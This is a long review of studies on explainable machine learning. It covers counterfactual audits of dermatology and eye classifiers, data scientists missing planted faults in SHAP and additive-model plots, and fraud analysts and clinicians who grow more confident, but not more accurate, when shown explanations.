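The counts don't show which attributes matter most to a classifier. How often an attribute appears depends on how strongly the classifier responds to it, but also on how many photographs it is relevant to, how readily the generator alters it and how easily a dermatologist notices it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

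A subtle change could have a large effect on the output and still barely appear in the notes. Other classifiers can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard, so image models may well use patterns that have no medical name. DeGrave also expects the generators to have trouble with large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter the size of a lesion even if size matters to the classifier. The audit can therefore give good evidence that a classifier uses pink tints, but it can't rule out that the classifier also uses something missing from the list.

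Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object more generally that such methods explain one opaque model with another. A difference between two images may come from the classifier or from the generator's own biases. DeGrave and colleagues have a partial answer. They retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes varied between images, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but generators of the same design could still share a bias.

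*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. This is evidence that the images are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

Kelly and colleagues don't use a generator. Their program finds a similar image that the classifier labels as diseased, identifies the pixels that are enough to produce that label, and shifts part of the original image towards those pixel values until the classifier changes its answer. They tested this on brain scans and skin lesions. The result needn't resemble any real disease, which they consider acceptable for an audit. It may be more faithful for that reason, but a dermatologist could also be unable to name what the altered pixels show.

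### From a visible change to a cause

The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit mostly recorded what changed. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) asked a panel to propose why each change affected the model's output. Their generator, StylEx, alters one attribute at a time, and they applied it to eight prediction tasks that used chest X-rays, retinal photographs or photographs of the outer eye. A medical specialist first described each change. Engineers, epidemiologists and other researchers then added notes, and the panel met to discuss possible causes. This process was somewhat less independent than the skin-cancer audit but allowed a wider range of explanations.

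One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye, and thicker eyeliner made that prediction more likely. The machine-learning researchers described the change as "eye makeup". The medical expert suggested that makeup was a proxy for sex, since women wear it more often and tend to have lower haemoglobin. Thicker eyeliner also shifted the model's prediction of the patient's sex, which supports this explanation. Other panel members asked whether the pattern would hold for darker skin or other eyeliner colours.

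Medical knowledge sometimes led the medical experts to expect the wrong relationship. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and average blood sugar tends to rise with age, so before they knew the result, they expected a thicker ring to go with a higher predicted chance of poor blood-sugar control. It went with a lower one. Researchers who knew the dataset helped find a likely reason. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes, which referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. Plots of the data supported this explanation.

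Another classifier predicted from chest X-rays whether a patient was Black, and a higher collarbone in the image lowered the predicted probability. Collarbones tend to appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside. The panel expected the opposite result because Black patients are admitted to hospital more often. But in this dataset, bedside images made up 75.9% of the X-rays of White patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients. This difference is consistent with the collarbone's effect on the prediction, but seven percentage points is too small to explain much of the classifier's performance (AUC 0.961). Lang and colleagues say that a complete explanation needs further work.

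In both cases, the panel had a definite expectation that the data could contradict, but their account of exposure in chest X-rays was harder to contradict. According to the paper's results section, overexposed, darker images raised the predicted chance of an abnormality, but according to its abstract, underexposure did. The panel suggested that bedside X-rays, which hospitals often take of sicker patients, vary more in exposure. That explanation would sound about equally plausible whether overexposure or underexposure raised the prediction.

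An automatic filter found 42 attributes across the eight tasks, and the panel discussed 15 of them in detail. One expert in each field had chosen these, partly because the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. The experts could see other changes but could not clearly describe or explain them. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how well people would interpret everything that such a method finds.

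Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, stress that the method produces hypotheses and does not establish causes. The panel's categories include known associations, possible new ones, and probable confounding, where a third factor such as sex produces the association. One possible new association is between pale eyelid margins and high blood sugar. It could reflect a gland disorder more common in people with diabetes, but the panel also listed makeup and medication as possible causes.

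### Testing an audit on known answers

None of this shows how often such an audit is right, because nobody knows in advance what a real melanoma classifier uses. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained classifiers, which they call positive controls, to detect one particular sign, such as pigmentation, and checked whether an audit would identify that sign. They used a related but automated audit. Its generator has seven adjustable settings, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use. A program raises one setting and records how much the classifier's output rises.

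The researchers set a rule for judging the audit's validity before the first run. For each positive control, the knob for the correct sign had to produce the largest rise, and that rise had to be statistically significant, for at least three of four kinds of starting image. The pigmentation control passed on all four. The control for blue-whitish veil, a hazy discolouration associated with melanoma, failed on all four, so the audit was not valid under this rule.

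The team traced the failure to the control. Veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The "high-veil" and "low-veil" training groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The control had apparently learned to detect other signs, which showed up in the audit. The blood-vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised the control's log-odds by 4.9, while the veil knob raised them by 1.2. But the veil knob was also unreliable, so the control may not have been the only problem.

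For the next test, the team matched each image that scored high on a sign with one that scored low on it but was similar on the other six. They trained 16 controls this way, four for each of four signs, and the audit found the correct sign in all 16. A common alternative, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each sign, found the correct sign in 11. This method had also passed the faulty veil control, because its examples of veil came from the same misleading scores.

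The same AI model had supplied the scores for both the generator and these controls, so a shared error could have made them agree. The team therefore relabelled the images with a second model and trained new controls. The audit recovered all 12 new controls, which covered three signs; the fourth sign had too few matched pairs to test. These results are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be, because the four controls for each sign used the same training pairs and both labelling models were trained on the same collection of images.

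The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, so there was no real connection between image and diagnosis to learn. Even so, 13% of the tests on these classifiers gave a positive and "significant" response. Four of the 18 would have passed the rule for positive controls as pigmentation detectors, and 11 responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob.

Pigmentation ranked first for all five classifiers in the dermatologists' audit, but it can also rank first for a classifier that has learned nothing about melanoma. The size of the response is better evidence. After adjusting for differences in scale, Rahman and colleagues found that real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation knob about four times as strongly as the average classifier trained on shuffled labels. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' finding that such classifiers use pigmentation. However,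 the knob raised a separate model's veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and its pigmentation score by only 3.2, so it did not test pigmentation alone.

No dermatologist looked at the counterfactual images in the 2026 study, so good results for its automated audit don't show that people would name the right differences. Researchers could test this by slipping pairs from known-answer and shuffled-label classifiers into the set that dermatologists read. The known-answer pairs would show how often dermatologists find the right sign, and the shuffled-label pairs would show how much they report when the classifier has learned nothing about melanoma.

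## Data scientists deciding whether a model is ready to use

The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers saw only images, but data scientists can usually check an explanation against the training data and code as well. Organisations often rely on them to say whether a model is ready. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists make that judgement with two popular tools. One fits an additive model and draws its curves, as in the pneumonia case. The other, SHAP, gives each input factor an attribution for each prediction, even when the model is too complex to read directly.

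### Faults in a census model

The team interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built a test around six of these problems. Eleven people at a large technology company took it. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a short tutorial and one of the tools. Six used the additive model and five used SHAP.

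| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the team had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so predictions spiked at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" appeared as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant factors | Two factors recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
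| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in wide bands, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked how to improve the model, using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing a problem. Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average. The last two probably have higher counts because the questions directed participants to them, and because participants could question the age of the census data without a plot. Participants had to spot the other four themselves, and did so in 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

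Some people saw the spike at 38 and accepted it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same faulty data, so its agreement with SHAP didn't show that the result was right.

### What the numbers on the plots mean

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. These participants couldn't explore the data themselves, but saw the results of common checks. Each plot had an axis labelled "Score" or "SHAP value", and the survey asked what it represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately for the plot of a single prediction, and 1.9% for the plot of a single factor. About half did not understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the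 correct answers in the data. Many others just repeated the axis title, though some of them may have known more than they wrote.

The SHAP numbers are hard to describe because their definition is not simple. They rest on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out how it applies to models. The input factors are the team, and the model's output for one person is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the factors in the set S are available. With n factors in total, the Shapley value of factor i is

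φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding a factor, taken over every order in which the factors could be added.

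Suppose a model has two factors, A and B. The expected output is 10 with neither factor, 20 with A alone, 14 with B alone and 30 with both.

- If A arrives first, it adds 10 (from 10 to 20), and B then adds 10 (from 20 to 30).
- If B arrives first, it adds 4 (from 10 to 14), and A then adds 16 (from 14 to 30).

A gets the average of 10 and 16, which is 13. B gets the average of 10 and 4, which is 7. Together they make 20, the difference between the output of 30 and the starting point of 10.

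A's 13 is easy to misread. Removing A lowers the output by 16 when B is present and by 10 when it isn't, not by 13. As with the loan applicant's −14, the number doesn't show what would happen at another value of A. The model's prediction is 30, not 13, and A doesn't account for 13/30 of it, because 10 of the 30 was there before either factor was added.

The numbers also depend on which factors are in the list. Suppose the data contains a third factor, C, which is an exact copy of B, much like the two education factors in the census data. Under one common way of handling absent factors, having either B or C is as good as having both. A now comes before both B and C in a third of the orderings and after at least one of them in the rest, so it gets ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 16 = 14. B and C get 3 each. The outputs are the same as before, but B has dropped from 7 to 3, and someone who overlooked the copy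 would underestimate how much that information matters. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive factor and C a stand-in for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different results for this reason.

### Why most people would have deployed it

The survey also asked how ready the model was for deployment. About two thirds of respondents considered it more or less ready, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave it a low rating.

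Nearly half of the participants had seen nonsensical explanations, in which the team had rearranged the factor names so that the least influential factors appeared to be the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real explanations, so they had not ignored the content. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their deployment ratings or in how many people voiced suspicions.

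Participants' accounts help explain this. Some trusted the tools because other people used them. One of the original eleven reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. A tool's popularity is some evidence that it calculates what it should, but no evidence about the census data or the model.

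Other participants made up stories to fit the plots. One person who saw the rearranged names wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and white race pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who saw the real explanations, thought that widowed people earned more because they were likely to inherit.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues saw the same habit in a trial with housing data for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023). Participants read their own ideas about names such as "crime rate" into the plots, so the team renamed the factors F1 to F5 for the main experiment. Renaming the factors makes people look at the plot, but it also removes the knowledge they would need to find a fault. For example, nobody could tell that a spike at 38 was odd if the factor were called F1.

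Many participants also leaned towards deployment from the start. Most of the high ratings were based on intuition and past projects. One person thought the performance figures looked good and would "deploy it and see if it works". To persuade a customer, some would simply have asked the customer to trust their judgement. They had some excuse, since the models were about 90% accurate on test data and a survey answer puts nobody at risk. But the test data probably had the same fault, in which case the spike at 38 would have raised the model's accuracy score.

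### When explanation methods disagree

A data scientist who doubts an explanation can try another method on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all expected the raw numbers to differ, but they worried when the methods named different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

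The team turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each factor to be in the same position. For example, one method's top three might be income, payment record and address, while another's are payment record, income and postcode. Two of the three match, so feature agreement is 0.67, but neither is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. But on images, LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, had a rank agreement of 0.85 with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.

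Two methods can disagree without either being faulty. In the example with A and B, a method that removed A from the full set would give it 16, while its Shapley value is 13. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities, so it would make sense to choose a method by deciding which quantity matters.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and the least popular method 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition better. In 23% of cases, participants said LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

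Relying on intuition seems especially risky, because an explanation that exposes a fault will often look wrong. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to decide, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Developers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

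### Does experience help?

The people who gave the census model low ratings generally used the tools as their designers intended. One asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another wondered whether a bank should approve loans for married people and not single ones, since marital status was the top factor. People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. People who thought they understood the plots better also tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49.

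People who had used machine learning for longer also tended to read the plots more accurately and to give lower deployment ratings. But these analyses were exploratory, and some of the links were weak, such as the correlation of −0.27 between experience and confidence that the model was reasonable. One person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged explanations.

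In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group that worked without the tools, which the 2020 study had lacked. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same census data, again with the spike at 38 and the redundant education factors. The group without the tools had to produce its own explanations, with the help of hints. It took almost 20 minutes on average and got 59.2% of the answers right. The groups with SHAP, additive curves or interactive dashboards took three to five minutes and got between 40.9% and 44.2% right. The team concluded that these groups had settled for answers that seemed good enough.

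The experiment is good evidence that ready-made plots can make people hasty, but its design may exaggerate the harm. The team wrote some of the wrong answers to look right to anyone who only glanced at the charts. One question asked what the model had predicted for a certain person, and a tempting wrong answer relied on one large negative bar, although the positive contributions added up to more. People without the tools saw that chart only if they asked for a hint, so they had less chance to make this mistake. In this experiment, prior experience did not keep people from settling for a plausible answer.

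Extra examples may help people more than extra dashboard features. Jalali and colleagues found that participants predicted a model's output better when they also saw explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactuals.

### Developers' use of the tools since 2025

In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) ran another test with planted faults, this time in Californian housing data. One fault swapped the labels for longitude and number of households, so latitude seemed very important for house prices and longitude hardly important. Of 21 participants, two found a fault using SHAP and one using LIME. Confidence in the model was still high overall. Two thirds of the participants were computer-science students, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. Weber suspects, based on an earlier survey, that experienced developers may use such tools mainly to confirm problems they already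 have in mind.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP on passenger records from the *Titanic*. The experts began with their own hypotheses and looked closely at only a few plots. Several dismissed SHAP because of oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that SHAP had helped to reveal them. The novices studied every plot but treated SHAP's output as the truth. One guessed that passengers in the most expensive class survived more often because they had more boats.

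Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally confident. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were early in their careers.

Popularity still influences which tools people choose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 52.9% gave ease of use or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 47.1% gave popularity and only 29.4% gave rigorous research. Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem for 44.1%. The same share compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is a sensible check but tends to favour explanations that match what experts already believe.

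Even so, 76.5% found the methods at least moderately helpful, although people who liked them may have been more willing to take part. The language-processing experts in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) were less satisfied, with only four out of 15 saying the methods they used met their goals.

Most of these studies tested people working alone, but in a company several people may influence the decision. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, distinguish between people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use the results, and find that these groups negotiate what counts as interpretable. A colleague whose job is to break the model might well have asked about the spike at 38. Naqvi and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that novices and experts should write down their interpretations separately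 before comparing them, so that the experts' doubts don't cut short the novices' exploration.

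## Fraud analysts shown the reasons for a score

Online shops often use a model to score each payment for fraud risk and have people review only the doubtful ones. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large retailer whose model automatically approved 82.1% of payments and declined 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the rest, spending about a minute on each. If their screen also shows reasons for the score, analysts have to work out what the reasons imply about the payment and how sure to be.

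Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether seeing the reasons for a score makes reviewers more accurate or only more confident. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, of whom only five were professional fraud analysts and 28 rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or high. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, while the others covered loans, income and pregnancy risks. The results are therefore mostly about technically trained people judging risk, not fraud analysts doing their usual work.

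Participants saw a risk score, the case details and usually an explanation. Some reviews left out the explanation for comparison. The explanation was a bar chart of the four factors with the largest attributions, along with short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each explanation used one of eight versions of Shapley values, always in the same layout, and participants did not know which version they were seeing.

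### What it means for a factor to be absent

A Shapley value averages how much the model's output changes when a factor joins the others. But most models cannot run with a factor missing, so the software has to put something in its place, and the formula does not say what. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how one formula can give several different attributions for this reason. The eight versions in the 2026 study fill the gap as follows:

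| Version | What stands in for the absent factors |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | Each factor's average |
| Uniform | Random values from a set range, all equally likely |
| Marginal | Values from other real cases, whatever the present factors are |
| Joint-marginal | The same, but with each absent factor drawn separately |
| Conditional | Values from real cases that resemble this one in the present factors |
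| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a different result |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range |

Suppose a model scores payments from a new device 80 and payments from a known device 20, and does not use the delivery address. Half of all past payments came from a new device, so the average score is 50. Those same payments were also the only ones sent to a new address. An analyst is reviewing a payment from a new device to a new address, which scores 80.

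- In the marginal version, the software fills in a missing device from any past payment, whatever the address. The address then makes no difference to the expected score. The device gets +30 and the address gets 0.
- In the conditional version, the software fills in a missing device only from payments that went to a new address, and all of those came from a new device. The address alone therefore raises the expected score from 50 to 80. Whichever factor comes first gets all 30 points, so on average each gets +15.
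- In the zero-baseline version, zero stands for a known device and a known address, so the starting point is 20. The device gets +60 and the address gets 0.

All three are correct, but the conditional version only shows how much knowing each fact helps predict the score. An analyst who took it as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the model penalises new addresses, and might waste time checking this address. The marginal version's weakness is that it runs the model on payments with a known device and a new address, which never occur in the records.

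Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this choice using the title of an earlier paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Specialists still disagree about it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one research team recommends the marginal approach for almost all purposes, while another prefers the conditional approach for risk management.

### More confident but no more accurate

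The study reports its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two situations. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both.

Three versions clearly raised participants' confidence in their decisions compared with no explanation. The odds ratios for a higher confidence rating were 1.58 for the conditional version, 1.55 for the counterfactual version and 1.49 for the mean baseline. A ratio of 1.58 would, for example, raise the share of decisions rated "strong" in confidence from 40% without an explanation to about 51%. The other five versions had ratios between 1.02 and 1.30, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is a little too strong.

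No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. But the highest, 1.19 for the joint-marginal version, has a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The explanations did not reliably save time either, and the zero-baseline version made a typical review 16% longer.

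The definitions themselves may not have caused the differences in confidence. To compare all eight versions fairly, the team trained neural networks to estimate the attributions quickly. For six versions, the estimate and a slower reference calculation agreed on the most important factor in 80–90% of cases. For the conditional and counterfactual versions, they agreed in only 63% and 53% of cases, respectively. These two versions raised confidence most, so charts that often had the wrong factor at the top may have reassured participants.

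An earlier experiment suggests why explanations might reassure people without helping them. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 students to judge whether a model's predictions of high income were right. The students got 59% right before they saw SHAP attributions and 61% afterwards, and a further test indicated that any real difference was under five percentage points. In their written reflections, they treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. The explanation comes from the same model and data as the score, so someone who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident without learning anything new about the case.

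The pattern also appears outside risk scoring. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles became more confident after seeing an AI's label and explanation, whether or not the label was right. Their agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47% to about 50%. However, language-model explanations did make people more accurate on the law-school questions that Cohen and colleagues used.

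### Confidence in a decision and confidence in a model

Doran and colleagues list five traits, one of which is confidence that the model's output is correct. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead measured how confident participants were in their own decisions. For example, if a payment has a high fraud score but the explanation shows that the score rests mainly on an obvious typing error, the analyst may approve the payment with great confidence because they no longer have any confidence in the score.

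The study does not directly show that explanations cause automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, though Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of it. Showing this would require comparing how often people accepted wrong scores with and without an explanation, but the accuracy results combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

Higher confidence without higher accuracy still usually worsens calibration. If explanations raise an analyst's confidence from 70% to 80% but they are still right only 70% of the time, they become overconfident. The same rise would improve the calibration of an analyst who had been underconfident. We can't tell from the study how many participants were in either position, because "moderate" confidence doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

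One result suggests that participants often missed the model's mistakes. For each step up in the size of the model's error, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. These figures combine all the reviews, including those without an explanation.

### Quality measures that did not predict what people found clear

Developers often use automatic tests to choose between explanation methods, because tests with people are slow and expensive. Some automatic tests remove the factors with the largest attributions, or add them back, and measure how quickly the model's certainty changes. Others measure how stable an explanation is or whether it concentrates on a few factors.

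None of these measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence in the 2026 study. The zero baseline did best on the removal test, but participants found it the most confusing version, with an odds ratio of 0.57 for a "clear" rating compared with the average explanation. The filtered conditional version concentrated on the fewest factors and did best when factors were added back, but its odds ratio was 0.68. Explanations that concentrated on a few factors were generally associated with lower confidence, although designers tend to assume that short explanations are easier to understand.

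These results count against using the tests to predict how people will respond, but not against using them to measure faithfulness, since a faithful explanation can be hard to read. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the tests for debugging. Clarity is not a good substitute for a test of usefulness either. The joint-marginal version was the clearest, with a ratio of 1.52, but it did not reliably improve decisions.

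### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Two earlier experiments had far fewer participants but a more realistic task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts review real payments from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer but a different design.

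| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Time per payment | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further and slowed the analysts by about 6 to 16 seconds per payment.

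Half of the payments in the 2021 sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second experiment, which matched the real rate among reviewed payments. Analysts who expected fraud to be as rare as usual would have approved too many payments in the 2021 sample. The second experiment also had more payments in each condition and let analysts pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. Because these things all changed at once, it is unclear which mattered most, and the apparent benefit in 2021 may have been due to chance.

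Accuracy is also a poor measure of this work. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed under any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost through mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

loss = Σ (cost of each mistake × value of the payment) / Σ (4 × value of each genuine payment)

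Missing a fraud costs 3 times the payment, or $300 on a $100 payment, because the shop loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Wrongly refusing a payment costs 0.8 times its value, or $80 on a $100 payment. This allows for a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's later purchases, which are worth three times as much. The 4 in the lower line is the present sale plus those later purchases. By this measure, the analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations, but the differences were not significant.

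The analysts still became more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data only, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with explanations. The increase over the score alone was significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter but not for SHAP. Practice might explain some of this, since the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order. However, confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone in the last two conditions, which used meaningless explanations based on random factors or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts evidently noticed that these explanations were bad, yet they performed about as well with them as with the real ones.

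Although the analysts were more confident, they did not refer fewer payments to a senior colleague. They referred 2.2% when they had only the score and 2.6–3.2% when they had a real explanation, which is not a significant change. This makes the rise in confidence somewhat less worrying, at least for these three people. Participants in the 2026 study could not refer decisions to anyone, so the study can't show whether extra confidence would have stopped them from asking for help.

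### What the experiments cannot show about daily work

Five of the seven researchers on the 2026 study list an affiliation with Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Feedzai staff also worked on both earlier experiments, so the three are not independent of one another. The company would presumably prefer to find that explanations help, so its involvement is not an obvious reason to doubt the negative results. The 2026 team has released its record of the reviews, but the payment data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work.

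Daily work also differs from an experiment in ways that could change the result. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often give them new priorities, such as during busy times like Black Friday, and that they regularly hear which decisions were wrong. This feedback might help them learn when an explanation is worth reading and correct any overconfidence. But they might also stop checking after months of sensible-looking explanations. Of the three analysts, one stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully double-checked them but expected to work faster as trust in the explanations grew.

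## Hospital clinicians shown heat maps from a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would make models safer for patients, because a clinician who can see that a model relies on something irrelevant should ignore its advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). The researchers gave clinicians predictions from faulty models, along with heat maps that they expected to make the faults obvious.

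The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps.

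Without AI, 73.0% of their assessments were correct. The predictions changed this as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not. The confidence interval for this difference is −2.7 to +7.2, so the heat maps may have done slight harm or may have recovered more than half of the loss caused by the model. The paper's conclusion that they "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is a little too firm. But even at the top of that range, the biased model would still have lowered clinicians' performance by about four points. The 1.5-point benefit of heat maps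 with the sound model could also be due to chance.

The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. This can be dangerous because a patient with heart failure who is misdiagnosed with pneumonia may receive antibiotics and go without treatment for heart failure.

Doctors in a real hospital might be more or less likely to notice a model's bias than those in this online survey. They can ask a radiologist, and a doctor who saw the model predict pneumonia for one 80-year-old after another would probably become suspicious without any heat map. But real faults are usually subtler. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice.

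### Highlighted bones

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of these heat maps. The model behind it had learned to predict age, but the team presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The patient did not have pneumonia. The heat map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae in yellow and green, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, and they could have made a mistake at any of the four steps of interpretation.

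The colours in a heat map mark the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction, but a clinician could easily think they mark where the model has found disease. The clinician would then see the highlighted collarbones as imprecise marking rather than evidence of a fault in the model.

The clinician also has to work out why bones would influence a pneumonia prediction. The model is using them to estimate age, but a clinician who doesn't know that models can learn such shortcuts is unlikely to think of this. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased. Those participants might have assumed that the heat map was imprecise, or that the model had detected something in the lung behind the bones, since the ribs overlap the lungs on an X-ray.

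Comparing the hypothesis with medical knowledge should be easier, because every clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs. But pneumonia is more common in old age, so a clinician who realised the model was using age might have found that reasonable. Age is a good reason to suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, but it isn't evidence that the X-ray shows pneumonia.

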